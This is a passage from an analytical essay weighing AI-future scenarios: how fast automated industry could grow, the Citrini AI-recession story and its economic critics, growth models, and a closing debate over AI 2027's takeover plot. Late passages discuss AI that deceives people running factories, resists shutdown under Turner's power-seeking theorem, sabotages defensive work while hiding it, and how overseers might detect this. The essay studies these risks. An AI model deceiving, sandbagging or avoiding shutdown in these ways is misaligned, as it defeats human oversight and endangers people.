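In a simple version, investors put a fraction *s* of the existing economy's output *Y* into an automated sector every year, and the sector reinvests everything it makes. Its capital *C* then grows according to

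*dC/dt = gC + sY*

If a unit of yearly output requires *k* units of capital, the new sector produces as much as the old economy after a time

*t = (1/g) ln(1 + gk/s)*

The amount invested matters little, because *s* appears inside a logarithm. If investors put in 13% of output, roughly what Americans now spend on physical capital, output doubles in about five years. If they put in 0.1%, it still doubles in about twelve.

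Binder then modelled 71 industries separately. Machinery and metals could double within months, but electricity and other utilities would grow more slowly because they need so much equipment. Even if people consumed no more than they do now and reinvested everything else, energy production could not double in the first two years. It would probably take about four years to double, and another two to double again. If people saved only 30% of output and new equipment took a year on average to come into use, the first doubling would take nearly seven years.

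The number of robots would rise from almost none to more than 20 million in about four years, and to hundreds of millions in eight. As a check, Binder cites a separate Epoch AI estimate, based on component supply, that factories could plausibly make 5 to 15 million humanoids a year by 2030 if demand surged.

The model assumes a planner who knows from the first day which industries to expand and never wastes a factory. Real investors would take time to believe in the new technology, and some would build the wrong things. But companies may automate much of the economy before AI can do every job, which would give the build-up a head start.

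### What a delay costs

In *AI 2040 and the Cult of Intelligence* (2026), the programmer George Hotz (geohot) complains that people who write about superintelligence have never had to ship a product. AI 2040, a later scenario linked from AI 2027's website, includes a picture of a data centre in the ocean, which he mocks by asking "Did you consider the barnacles?" His own company, comma, makes a device about as complex as a mobile phone. Suppliers send the wrong part, a chip warps in the oven, or something fails after twenty minutes for no obvious reason. Cheap freight from China takes three weeks by sea, and a factory needs three months to make a chip.

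InternetUA's *Суперінтелект впирається у фізичний світ* (2026) reports a similar argument that Bob McGrew, a former head of research at OpenAI, made in a podcast interview. A first ride in a driverless taxi thrills passengers, but by the third they notice that they are still stuck in traffic. He argued that even an AI that could design a shell of solar collectors around the Sun would need bulldozers to clear the ground for a bulldozer factory.

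Binder's method can measure how much these delays matter. If an economy doubles every year, steel that sits in an unfinished factory for a year could have become twice as much steel by the time the factory opens. Waiting has therefore doubled the steel's effective cost. In general, a delay of length *t* multiplies the cost by *2^(t/T)*, where *T* is the doubling time:

| Delay | Economy doubles every year | Every month | Every ten days |
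|---|---|---|---|
| Three weeks at sea | 1.04 | 1.6 | 4 |
| Three months to make a chip | 1.2 | 8 | more than 500 |
| One year to build a factory | 2 | about 4,000 | about 100 billion |

Hotz's examples are therefore a weak objection to an economy that doubles every year but a very strong one to an economy that doubles every ten days. The faster economy could exist only if its engineers found ways to make chips and build factories in days.

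Binder includes construction delays in his estimates and still gets a doubling time well under two years. Most factories take one or two years to build, though Tesla built one in Shanghai in 168 days. The average delay is about half the construction time, because some of the materials arrive near the end.

But these are construction times, and a company may wait much longer for a permit or for a new mine to open. If a mine took ten years to produce its first ore in an economy that doubled every year, the delay would multiply the mine's effective cost by about a thousand. Growth would have to slow until the delay added less to the cost. Owners could expand existing mines first and use other metals where possible, so the delay might not matter for the first few doublings. Binder's model doesn't determine when it would start to matter.

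Comments under *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* suggest that advanced chips might be the main bottleneck, because the industry that makes them is very complex and has long lead times, though one comment adds that this probably wouldn't prevent a fairly fast industrial explosion. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the equipment an automated economy needs, so it could afford to spend much more on them. He admitted that he hadn't looked into this in detail, and that one of his larger categories could be hiding the problem. More spending helps only if it can produce chip-making machines quickly enough, and the tables can't show whether it would.

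### How fast could a power system copy itself?

*The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* looks for ways to grow faster with existing technology, such as removing equipment that only human workers need. Binder then considers technology that engineers might develop later, starting with energy, because every industry uses it and no economy can keep growing faster than its power supply.

The energy payback time is how long a power source takes to produce the energy that went into making it. If a solar panel takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 megajoules a day, its payback time is ten days. One panel can't supply the energy for another any sooner, even if labour, materials and factories cost nothing. A very large field of panels could double in about seven days if each new panel helped to power the making of the next ones.

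Today's large solar installations take about a year to generate the energy used to make them, partly because their makers design them to last 25 years. In an economy that doubles every few weeks, a panel that lasts one year is good enough. With help from Anthropic's AI Claude, Binder therefore designed a panel that is little more than a plastic film. Robots would unroll it over the ground and staple it down. With iron-air batteries for the night and power lines 1,000 kilometres long, the system would take about ten days to generate the energy used to make it. After adding the energy to build the factories and the time to process the materials, Binder found that the system could double in 16 days at best.

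This is a limit on speed, not a prediction. If the figures are right, a shortage of energy would not by itself stop an economy from doubling in a few weeks. But Binder warns that robots, vehicles and chips have longer supply chains than solar panels and could hold growth back more. The design also uses components not yet proven in service. Its solar cells aren't in large-scale use, and engineers have tested the battery's catalyst for only hundreds of hours, but it would have to last a year.

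The fastest-growing algae double every couple of hours in good conditions, which is one reason to think faster copying is possible. But algae don't generate electricity or send it across a continent. Very small machines that used their power where they generated it could avoid the cost of long power lines, and Binder can't rule out that such machines could double their energy production in several days.

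### Forethought's three stages

Researchers at Forethought, an organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, divide the industrial explosion into three stages. At first, AIs tell human workers what to do. Robots then replace the workers, and eventually microscopic machines replace the robots.

In the first stage, workers might wear cameras and microphones so that an AI could advise them as they work. Forethought estimates that this could make each worker about twice as productive. Better management could make firms three times as productive, and people who had lost office jobs could double the number of manual workers. The three factors multiply to twelve, which Forethought rounds to a tenfold increase in physical output within a few years.

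That estimate is probably too high. The best firms are more productive partly because they employ the best workers, so the first two factors overlap. Ten times as much output would also need far more materials, equipment and energy, however well the AI managed people. In Binder's model, energy production takes about four years to double and six to quadruple, even with robots. A tenfold increase in output within a few years would therefore require industry to use much less energy per product.

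For the second stage, Forethought uses two methods to estimate that the number of robots could double in about a year. The first starts with American manufacturing, which each year produces about half the value of its factories and machines, and so would need two years to reproduce them. Running the factories around the clock under better management could shorten this to a year or less. The second starts with a $100,000 robot that does $240,000 of work a year and so pays for itself in five months. But doubling the robots that quickly would mean building new factories within weeks, at great expense, so Forethought lengthens this estimate to between one and two years. It then reduces the estimate to about a year because AI would do the design and management cheaply.

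Forethought's figure is very close to Binder's, but the agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems, because Forethought credits Binder and a colleague with suggesting the first method.

Growth would then speed up as robots became cheaper to make. In many industries, costs fall by half after production doubles a certain number of times, and Forethought expects this to take between one and five doublings for robots. If it takes three, and the number of robots doubles once a year at first, the first three doublings take three years, the next three a year and a half, and the next three nine months. After five and a quarter years there would be 512 times as many robots, doubling about every six weeks. If this pattern continued, the number would become infinite after six years.

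This is the same kind of curve that produced an infinite time horizon in AI 2027's timelines model, and it is just as sensitive to one uncertain number. If costs halve after every doubling, the number of robots becomes infinite in two years. If they halve after every five doublings, it takes ten. Forethought expects growth to level off when robots double in days or weeks, because rat populations can double in about six weeks and fruit fly populations in days. But those rates of cost reduction come from industries that had years to learn from each doubling. If a factory takes three months to build and its design has been obsolete for six weeks by the time it is finished, engineers can't learn much from it.

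### Possible is not the same as likely

Binder discussed his work with Fin Moorhouse of Forethought in the podcast episode *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026). Someone who reposted the episode on an effective altruism forum commented that Binder had shown an industrial explosion was possible, but that his analyses "say very little about its likelihood". The same person put the risk of human extinction in the next ten years at about one in ten million.

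The comment about likelihood is largely fair. Binder's growth rates depend on AI that can do people's cognitive work, robots skilled enough to do the physical work, and people who choose to build them. Input-output tables contain no evidence about any of these. Binder says that economists who predict slow growth are in effect predicting that full automation won't happen, and that they may be right. He is more confident that governments could not stop the build-up for ever, because any country that allowed it would become much richer than the others, but this is a claim about politics that he doesn't test with his data.

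Still, anyone who gave an industrial explosion a very low probability because they thought it was physically impossible should now give it a higher one. Working out how fast output could double also changes the estimated chance of a build-up by a particular date. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that the necessary AI will arrive within ten years, equally likely in each year. If output then takes four years to double, the AI has to arrive in the first six years for output to double within the decade, so the chance of that is at most 30%. If doubling takes seven years, the chance is at most 15%.

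In a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Alexander considers a similar argument that a critic might make: the danger is a century away because AI will take many years to surpass us, many more to spread through the economy, and still more to become more powerful than we are. He replies that it is hard to choose probabilities for these delays that leave less than a 5–10% chance of the worst outcome within a decade. Binder's numbers support Alexander against the assumption that the physical build-up must take generations, but not the 5–10% itself, which also depends on when the AI arrives and what its goals are.

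### Which speeds survive

If AI could do all human work, it looks physically possible for the economy to double in roughly four to seven years, and then every year or two after that. Kokotajlo and colleagues predicted that superhuman AI would have a greater impact over the next decade than the Industrial Revolution. In Binder's model, an economy could grow to many times its present size within ten years of full automation, so their prediction is reasonable as a claim about how much factories could produce, provided that the AI arrives early enough in the decade.

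AI 2027's date for the end of the build-up is harder to defend. Its AIs reach superintelligence in about early 2028 and stop needing people in 2030, which gives them two or three years for the build-up. In Binder's model, the energy supply would barely have doubled by then, if at all.

The amount of metal needed is a problem only for the most ambitious version of the plan. Binder's lightweight solar system would need about 500 million tonnes of iron and 16 million tonnes of copper to supply all the power the world uses now, which is less than the world produces in a year. Kaveh's worry about moving materials matters little at this scale. But covering all the land on Earth would take about 160 billion tonnes of iron and more than three times the copper in all known resources. World steel production is nearly two billion tonnes a year, and even if it doubled every year, making enough would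 take more than six years. A machine could not cover the prairies and icecaps this way by 2030, though it might cover much of them in the following decade.

But the AIs might need far less. They would need enough robots to run the mines, power stations and factories that keep them going. Twenty million robots working day and night would work as many hours as 88 million full-time employees, several times the workforce of American manufacturing. In Binder's model, that many robots would exist about four years after automation. So 2030 looks too early by a year or two, a much smaller error than Kaveh suggests. Kokotajlo and colleagues could reply that a superintelligence would invent better methods than those of 2017. It probably would, but then the date depends on inventions that nobody has described or costed.

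Industry could double in weeks only at a late stage, after engineers have made short-lived solar panels work, replaced slow chip factories and removed most of the waiting between steps. Estimates of what this would take rule out scenarios that go from today's industry to weekly doubling within a few months, as well as those in which a machine copies the world's supply chains overnight.

These limits don't apply to an AI that uses what people have already built. If it can persuade, pay or deceive the people who run factories and power stations, it can get their output immediately. How far it could get would then depend on how those people react.

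## Does the economics of the scenarios hold?

An AI that could do office work might disrupt an economy long before it controlled a factory. In February 2026, the investment research firm Citrini Research and the investor Alap Shah described how this could happen by 2028. Economists and traders then checked the scenario's reasoning more thoroughly than they had for any earlier story about AI.

Citrini Research's *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence* (2026), better known as "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", is a mock memo to investors dated June 2028. Citrini Research introduces it as "a scenario, not a prediction" and adds at the end that some of it certainly won't happen. In the scenario, the best AIs of 2028 are smarter than almost all humans at almost everything, but the plot requires only AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) that are good enough to write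 business software and do the shopping.

### From cheap software to bad mortgages

In the scenario, the trouble starts with software companies. By 2026 a competent developer with a coding agent can copy a typical business program in weeks, so customers threaten to build their own and get large discounts. ServiceNow charges clients for each employee who uses its software, so when clients lay off 15% of their staff, it loses 15% of its licences with them. It then lays off 15% of its own staff and spends the savings on AI.

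In the scenario, people's AI agents start to compare every price and avoid every fee in 2027. Travel sites, insurers, estate agents, the delivery company DoorDash and card companies such as Mastercard all lose income that had depended on customers being busy or lazy. Office workers who lose their jobs take worse ones, which pushes down wages in those jobs too. One product manager goes from earning $180,000 a year to earning $45,000 as an Uber driver. People who still have good jobs save more in case they are next. Spending falls, so companies cut more jobs and buy more AI, in "a feedback loop with no natural brake".

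The loop then reaches the financial system. Software companies default on loans from investment funds. The funds' managers had bought life insurers and put policyholders' savings into the same loans. Markets crash in November 2027. By June 2028 unemployment is 10.2%, American shares have fallen 38% from their peak in October 2026, and labour's share of national income has dropped from 56% to 46% in four years. Investors have begun to doubt the $13 trillion US home mortgage market, because it depends on office workers keeping their incomes. Citrini Research doesn't predict $13 trillion in losses, and late payments in the story are still well below their 2008 level.

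Some of the scenario's numbers are inconsistent. Every dollar saved on staff supposedly goes into AI, but the example company cuts its wage bill from $100 million to $70 million and raises its AI budget from $5 million to $20 million, so only half of the savings go into AI. The scenario also includes an estimate that a 2% fall in office employment would cut discretionary spending by 3–4%. Office workers do about 75% of that spending in the scenario, so if 2% of them stopped all discretionary spending, the direct effect would be a 1.5% fall. The rest would have to come from people who still had jobs but spent less out of fear, or from layoffs that hit the biggest spenders hardest.

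### What happened to share prices

The essay appeared on a Sunday, and the social media post that launched it got 19 million views in a day, according to Axios' *The AI doom-and-gloom scenario captivating Wall Street* (2026). On Monday the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell 1% and the Dow Jones fell 1.7%. The Associated Press report published by PBS, *Stocks drop after Trump ramps up new tariffs and investors dump potential* (2026), gave President Trump's new tariffs as the first reason and fears about AI as the second.

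Falls in particular companies are better evidence that the essay mattered. American Express lost 7% and Mastercard nearly 6%, and traders blamed the essay, according to Wealth Professional's *Stocks discover there is no “Liberation Day” from tariffs or AI risk*. But IBM fell 13% on the same day, after the AI company Anthropic announced new programming abilities. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that this might be the first market dip partly caused by "a self-published work of fiction". According to the *Financial Times*, quoted in Fortune (2026), the market was expensive and investors had been looking for an excuse to sell.

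In *The Citrini post is just a scary bedtime story*, the economist Noah Smith doubted that the post had told investors anything new. Analysts who follow Mastercard had presumably already thought about AI, so he suspected that traders sold the shares the post named because it scared them. Even if the sellers had good reasons, Mastercard could lose business to cheaper rivals without a recession.

### When wages turn into profits

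Smith separated the essay's claims about which companies AI would damage from its claim that the damage would crash the economy. He took no side on the companies, but he complained that Citrini Research had used no explicit macroeconomic model for the crash, so readers couldn't see which assumptions produced it.

A very simple model is enough to show what the story needs. Suppose an economy's income is 100, of which workers earn 56 and owners earn 44. Workers spend 90% of their wages and owners spend 40% of their profits, which comes to 68. Businesses and the government spend the other 32, on things such as factories and schools. If *Y* is total income and *w* is labour's share of it, then

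*Y = 0.9wY + 0.4(1 − w)Y + 32*

Now AI moves ten points of income from workers to owners, as in the story. If total income stayed at 100, households would spend only 63, and sellers would be left with unsold goods worth 5. They would cut production, which would lower income and then spending, and the cycle would repeat until total income settled at about 86.5. If businesses and the government spent 5 more, total income could stay at 100.

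| | Before | Wages lose ten points, other spending stays at 32 | Wages lose ten points, other spending rises to 37 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages | 56 | 39.8 | 46 |
| Profits | 44 | 46.7 | 54 |
| Household spending | 68 | 54.5 | 63 |
| Other spending | 32 | 32 | 37 |
| Total income | 100 | 86.5 | 100 |

Total demand therefore falls when other spending rises by less than household spending drops. Household spending drops by the amount of income that moves from workers to owners times the difference between the shares of income they spend, here 10 × (0.9 − 0.4) = 5. If AI also raised what the economy could produce to 110, other spending would have to rise by 8.7 for all the output to be sold.

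The table helps with the critics' most common objection, which is about accounting. Citrini Research had described "Ghost GDP" as output that appears in the national accounts but never circulates. The economist Brian Albrecht (2026) replied in *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories* that there is no such thing, because every dollar of output is by definition a dollar of income to somebody. Pierre Yared, then acting chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, said that the essay "violates some of the basic accounting in economics", according to PYMNTS's *White House Economist Rejects AI Doomsday Fears*. He thought AI would either raise production, income and spending together or fail to deliver on its promise.

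They are right about Ghost GDP, but the crash doesn't depend on it. In the middle column, the accounts balance and the economy is still in a deep recession. The rule that output equals income rules out a boom in which nobody spends, but total spending can still fall short when a useful technology arrives. In the essay, GDP does shrink in the first half of 2027.

Albrecht also pointed out that owners' savings pay for investment, and that technology companies in the story spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres. But only a rise in that spending would help fill the gap. The story puts it at $150–200 billion a quarter, or $600–800 billion a year. Citadel Securities' *2026 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026), a reply from a large trading firm, put actual AI investment in early 2026 at $650 billion. The increase is therefore at most $150 billion, while the gap is 5% of a $28 trillion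 economy, or $1.4 trillion. On the story's own figures, data centres would fill only about a tenth of it. The rest would have to come from elsewhere, such as other investment, spending by owners who had become much richer, or government cheques. In the example, the government could fill the gap by borrowing 5.6 and giving it to people who spend 90% of what they receive.

### Cheaper goods and fixed debts

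The model leaves out prices, which Paul Krugman thought decisive in *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*. He accepted that people who lost money to AI would spend less. But if AI makes many things cheaper, other people's incomes go further and they buy more, so he saw no reason for total demand to fall. He couldn't think of a new technology that had caused an economic crisis by destroying an industry. Video rental shops were everywhere in 2005 and disappeared within a few years without causing one, and the technology boom of the 1990s caused a recession only when it ended. These cases are useful, but each concerned a small part of the economy, while the office jobs in Citrini Research's story are half of all employment.

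Krugman allowed an exception for the case where the losers are deep in debt. Suppose the product manager who now earns $45,000 owes $40,000 a year on her mortgage. Cheaper travel and insurance hardly help her, because the mortgage payment stays the same and leaves her $5,000 for everything else. Her spending would fall by far more than her former employer's shareholders would increase theirs. He said there was no evidence that the people most exposed to AI had debts like this.

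His argument depends on whether the people who lose their jobs can repay their loans, not on the size of the mortgage market. The borrowers in the story put down 20% of the price, and San Francisco house prices fall 11% in the year to June 2028. Someone who had bought a $1 million house at the start of that year with an $800,000 loan could still sell it for $890,000 and pay off the loan, though they would lose their home and most of their savings. Prices would have to fall about twice as far before such loans became dangerous to lenders, but a rush of forced sales could push prices down further.

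Albrecht argued that prices are the natural brake that Citrini Research thought was missing. When a service becomes cheaper, people buy more of it or spend the savings on something else. If AI agents cut the fees on a $30 takeaway from $10 to $2, the customer saves $8, and whoever receives that money next will hire people or buy things. The essay includes DoorDash's loss of the $8 but omits what happens to the money afterwards. Albrecht's argument describes well how economies usually adjust, but the adjustment can be slow, and a laid-off manager may spend a year looking for work before a new business hires her.

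His argument about jobs relies on comparative advantage, which guarantees that people have something to do as long as AI is scarce, but doesn't guarantee them a decent wage. Suppose AI is 100 times better than people at coding and 10 times better at caring for patients. An AI that does an hour's worth of human care gives up ten hours' worth of human coding, while a person gives up only one. People should therefore do the caring, even though AI is better at both. But if an AI carer costs $5 an hour to run and does ten times as much as a person, nobody will pay a person more than 50 cents an hour for the same care. Hanson's copied workers pushed wages down in the same way. Albrecht accepted that wages might fall in some tasks and described this as the adjustment that keeps people in work.

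### How fast companies could replace people

In early 2026 unemployment was 4.28%. To reach 10.2%, about 9.5 million of America's 160 million workers would have to lose their jobs and find no others. If all of them were office workers, nearly one in eight office workers would be out of work. In an interview reported in Bloomberg's *Citrini Report Author Maps Out Playbook for Dealing With AI* (2026), Shah described a smaller shock, in which companies cut 5% of office workers, and called for a tax on gains from AI to soften the effects. Those cuts would affect about 4 million people and raise unemployment to only about 6.8%, even if none of them found other work. More than half of the rise in the story would then have to come from the fall in spending, the step economists found least convincing.

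Citadel Securities doubted that even the first wave could come so quickly. New technologies usually spread along an S-curve. Adoption is slow while they are expensive and awkward, speeds up as costs fall, and slows again when the remaining customers have less to gain. In surveys, daily use of AI at work was stable, and job advertisements for software engineers had risen 11% in a year. This was evidence against a collapse already under way in February 2026. It is only weak evidence about 2028, because adoption is also nearly flat early in an S-curve.

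Citadel Securities also argued that computing would get more expensive if every company tried to replace its staff at once, and that companies would keep a worker whenever computing cost more for the same task. There must be a price at which that happens, but in the story an AI agent does the $180,000 product manager's job for $200 a month, or $2,400 a year. The price would have to rise 75-fold before she became the cheaper choice, and about 19-fold if she offered to work for $45,000. The firm expected that replacing office workers would take orders of magnitude more computing than the world was using, so a large rise is possible, but it didn't estimate one. The objection is stronger as a limit on quantity, because companies can't replace workers with AI until there are enough chips to run it.

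Citadel Securities concluded that a lasting slump would require faster adoption, near-total replacement of labour, no help from the government, hardly any new investment and unlimited computing. Near-total replacement is too strict a condition, because the slump in the example above begins while workers still earn 46% of income, and ordinary recessions start with much smaller shocks. A lasting slump depends mostly on the other conditions, especially those about investment and government help.

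### What survives of the Citrini scenario

A milder version of the story has a historical precedent. In Britain in the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries, output per person rose but wages stagnated. The economist Robert Allen named this Engels' pause, after Friedrich Engels, who had noticed it. Nick Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* that the technology analyst Paul Kedrosky raised it in the essay's defence. Analysts at the Bank of America Institute had found that profits were again rising relative to wages, and Allen believed a new pause had begun in Britain and America in the early 1970s.

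The precedent supports the claim that a new technology can enrich owners for decades before it helps workers, but it counts against the crash, since the British economy kept growing throughout. The change was also much slower than in the story. By Citrini Research's figures, labour's share fell by eight percentage points between 1974 and 2024. In the story it falls by another ten in four years, about sixteen times as fast.

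*THE 2028 GLOBAL INTELLIGENCE BOOM*, Bloch's companion story, starts from the same premise and reaches the opposite ending. Both stories are coherent, just as stories about a hostile superintelligence and a kind one can both be. To choose between them, a reader has to know how much owners would spend and invest and how heavily the losers had borrowed. Adding more imaginary headlines to either story would not settle that. Axios reported that Ernie Tedeschi, chief economist at the payments company Stripe, found it helpful to think through the risks, but that his default answer to whether AI would be radically different from every earlier shock was "No, not fundamentally."

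The essay was useful even though its central step was weak. Because it named companies, sums and dates, its critics could say exactly which step they rejected, and within a week they had listed conditions for an AI recession that people can monitor. Vaguer warnings about lost jobs had been less useful. The essay's premise was not as carefully thought through as its details. An economy whose AIs are smarter than almost everyone and make most people's purchases would probably have undergone bigger changes than a rise in unemployment to 10%.

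### One slow task

Citrini Research and its critics argued about what would happen to spending over a two-year period. Other scenarios depend on how much an economy could *produce* over decades if AI did more and more of the work. Economists do have explicit models of this, and they disagree mostly about bottlenecks.

Imagine an economy with two equally important tasks, designing houses and building them. AI takes over design and people still do the building. The result depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one thing can make up for less of another. Suppose it is 0.5, so that when building becomes 10% more expensive relative to design, customers use only about 5% less of it relative to design. If *D* is the amount of design and *B* the amount of building, both starting at 1, output is

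*Y = 1/(0.5/D + 0.5/B)*

When AI makes design ten times as productive, output rises from 1 to 1.82, and at a hundred times it reaches 1.98. If design became unlimited, the first term would vanish and output would be exactly 2, because building would be no more productive than before. If AI takes over building as well and makes both tasks a hundred times as productive, output also rises a hundredfold, and there is no ceiling.

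The ceiling depends heavily on the elasticity, as the same calculation with other values shows:

| Productivity in design | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 times | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| Unlimited | 2 | unlimited | unlimited |

The limit also depends on what the architects do next. If they were half of the workforce and all retrain as builders, the amount of building doubles and the limit rises from 2 to 4. More generally, if AI does a fraction *b* of all tasks without limit and people move to the others, output can reach *1/(1 − b)²* times its old level. That is 4 times with half of the tasks automated, 100 times with 90%, and 10,000 times with 99%. Automating the last few tasks therefore raises the limit far more than automating the first few. The same logic applies to Thorstad's example of the program with one slow step,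 except that nobody can move to the slow step and help.

Bottlenecks also affect how income is divided. In a competitive market with an elasticity of 0.5, builders would earn half of all income at the start and 91% once design was ten times as productive, because building would be the bottleneck. For labour's share to collapse, as it does in Citrini Research's story, AI must replace people across most tasks or be easy to substitute for them. A writer who argues that bottlenecks will slow growth should therefore expect workers in the remaining jobs to do well. Bottlenecks are also a weaker reason to expect slow growth for someone who predicts that wages will collapse.

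### What the growth models find

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones worked out the general case in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019). They combined automation with the economist William Baumol's observation that industries whose productivity rises quickly tend to shrink as a share of the economy. Farming, for instance, came to feed more people with fewer workers and shrank to a tiny part of national income. In their model, this effect can keep growth steady even if automation continues forever. In the formula above, for example, if machines take over 2% of the remaining tasks every year, the ceiling on output keeps rising by about 4% a year, without any explosion.

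Research is the exception they worried about. Let *A* be the level of technology. If a fixed number of people do the research, new ideas arrive at a rate proportional to *A^f*, where *f* is positive if old ideas help people find new ones and negative if the easy ideas run out. Now suppose that machines do all the research, and that better technology provides proportionately more machines. Then

*dA/dt = cA^(1+f)*

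where *c* is a constant. If *f* is zero, technology grows exponentially. If *f* is even slightly above zero, it becomes infinite on a finite date, and if *f* is negative it grows ever more slowly in percentage terms. Aghion and his co-authors thus found that an intelligence explosion is possible in an ordinary economic model. They also gave reasons why it might not happen, including research tasks that machines can't do and ideas that get too hard to find. Falling research productivity, which Thorstad documented for drugs, suggests that *f* is negative in at least some fields.

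Epoch AI built a larger model, GATE, which Ege Erdil and colleagues described in *GATE: An Integrated Assessment Model for AI Automation* (2025). In the model, investment buys computing power and better algorithms, which determine what share of tasks AI can do and how much AI labour there is. The extra output then pays for more investment. With its usual settings, the model produces growth far above anything on record. But it assumes that enough computing power will eventually automate every task, and that society invests as well as it possibly could. Its builders offer it more as a way to explore assumptions than as a forecast. Anyone can change the settings and see which ones the explosive growth depends on, whereas Citrini Research's readers could not test its scenario this way.

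Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti reached a much milder result in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), whose subtitle is "How Weak Links Tame the Growth Explosion". A weak link is a task that people still do and that other tasks can't easily replace. Jones and Tonetti measured how much past American growth came from giving work to machines, which improve faster than people do, and used the results to set the numbers in a model where AI gradually automates both production and research. Growth accelerates in the model, but output is only 4% higher in 2040 than it would have been without the acceleration, and 19% higher in 2060.

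The two models differ mainly in how soon the last tasks are automated. Jones and Tonetti based their pace of automation on history, which is sensible for a technology that resembles earlier ones. But history contains no machine that could take over nearly all cognitive tasks within a few years, so their figures can't show what would follow if one arrived. GATE allows for such a machine because Epoch AI assumed one. Even a superintelligence, if it only did cognitive work, would leave output limited by people in every job that needs hands. Binder's physical estimates have robots doing those jobs too, which is why they are so much faster than anything Jones and Tonetti found.

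Weak links are a serious objection to AI 2027 and similar stories at the stage where AI does only the coding or only the office work. Kokotajlo and his co-authors accepted a version of this objection, since the coders in their scenario become thirty times faster but speed up research only fourfold. The objection loses its force once machines can do everything, and it can't be used to predict whether reaching that point will take five years or fifty.

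### Cowen's demand for a model

Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University who later joined the critics of the Citrini essay, has asked for the same discipline in arguments about extinction. On the podcast *EconTalk* in 2023, he complained that he could find no mathematical model of how AI was supposed to end the world. Climate scientists and epidemiologists publish models whose assumptions skeptics can examine and compare with data, and he thought people who expected AI to kill everyone should do the same.

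Some answered that parts of the argument were already formal. In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), Alexander Turner and colleagues proved that in many simplified environments, an agent with most possible goals does best by keeping its options open, which usually includes not being switched off. This is a precise version of the claim that resources and survival help with almost any goal. But the theorem is about agents that choose perfectly, and it leaves open whether the methods companies use to train AI produce such agents.

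Another answer is that, as Kovarik and colleagues feared, a model good enough to settle the question may be impossible to solve. Climate modellers can also test their models against a century of temperatures, but there is no such record for superintelligence. These difficulties excuse the lack of a complete model, but not the lack of partial ones. The model of wages and profits above has one equation and some invented numbers, yet it shows that Ghost GDP was a distraction and that the question should have been about investment.

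A bad model could also easily satisfy Cowen's demand. AI 2027 came with a model of its dates, and one small percentage in it determined the answer. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), Charles Jones built a proper economic model of how much risk of extinction people should accept in return for faster growth. The answer varies greatly with how quickly extra wealth stops making people better off. But Jones had to supply the chance that AI kills everyone as one of the inputs.

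## Do people and institutions in the scenarios react as real ones would?

Cowen wanted a model of how AI might end the world. A good one would have to include how people respond when they notice the danger. Critics often complain that scenario writers forget this and show AI advancing rapidly while governments, rival companies, courts and the public don't react.

This is only partly fair to AI 2027, in which the American and Chinese governments react strongly to each other, though hardly anybody reacts effectively to the AI. Kokotajlo and colleagues describe both governments taking charge of their countries' AI projects, while the laboratories tighten security and stop releasing their best models. Most other countries, and even parts of the American government, then have no idea how far AI has come. They learn about the race to superintelligence after a leak to the *New York Times*, but they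 can't stop it.

### The second-strongest AI

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argued in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that the scenario leaves out most of what people would do to defend themselves. He expects superhuman AI later than 2027 but set that disagreement aside. He pointed out that even in the darker ending, cures for cancer and ageing exist by 2029, yet everyone's defences stay roughly as they were. If the strongest AI can cover fields with factories by 2030, he wrote, the second-strongest should be able to install air filters and sensors in buildings.

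Buterin tested this on the biological attack that kills almost everyone in the story. Epidemiologists measure how infectious a disease is by its R0, the number of people one infected person would infect if nobody were immune. An outbreak dies out when precautions bring that number below one. Buterin guessed that cleaner air could cut transmission by a factor of 4, instant tests, so that infected people know to stay at home, by a factor of 3, and a general boost to the immune system by a factor of 1.5, which multiply to a factor of 18.

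Buterin estimated a 10- to 20-fold reduction in transmission. Measles has an R0 of about 12 to 18, so a twentyfold reduction would stop it, but a tenfold reduction would leave it at 1.2 to 1.8, which is enough to keep spreading. An engineered disease could also be more infectious than measles. Buterin claimed only that the attack would probably fail in part, and that this might deter an AI that already had a lot to lose. He didn't claim that people would win such a war.

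His argument about computer security is stronger. AI 2027 describes 100 million superintelligent copies thinking at 2,400 times human speed. He wrote that if they couldn't together write secure software for the systems that keep people alive, we should doubt that superintelligence is as powerful as it is in the story. A writer who assumes a capability has to let defenders use it too, or explain why they can't.

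Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, tried to explain why people in the scenario can't defend themselves. In the darker ending, nobody learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone, so the only AIs good enough to design the defences are the ones planning the attack, and they can quietly do the work badly. He also expected power to be concentrated in very few companies by then. A loyal AI six months behind would probably lose, and he thought that making an AI loyal would set a company back by more than three months.

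Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, replied that a six-month lag seemed fine because a takeover would need years of physical construction. The story's dates support him. Its AIs reach superintelligence in about early 2028 and attack in mid-2030, so a rival AI six months behind would have nearly two years to prepare. It would have longer on Binder's estimates of how fast industry can grow. But the rival would have to be loyal, and its owners would have to stay independent of the leading company.

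Davidson also suggested a way to catch an AI that was holding back. The company could ask human experts for the fifty best defensive projects and compare their list with the AI's. If the AI had missed a very good idea, people would have reason to suspect it. Kokotajlo doubted that they would agree on what was suspicious. He wrote that outside experts could easily list reforms OpenAI should make to stop a few people from gaining too much power, and that OpenAI has probably made none of the top ten. In his view, people still don't agree that the company is acting suspiciously.

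Another commenter, Lukas Finnveden, thought a company's staff would have far more power over their own AI than a few campaigners have over OpenAI. Kokotajlo accepted that things would be different if the whole company distrusted its AI, but he had imagined leaders who trusted it and a few worried junior employees. Their disagreement, which had started with germs and air filters, was by this point mostly about politics within the company.

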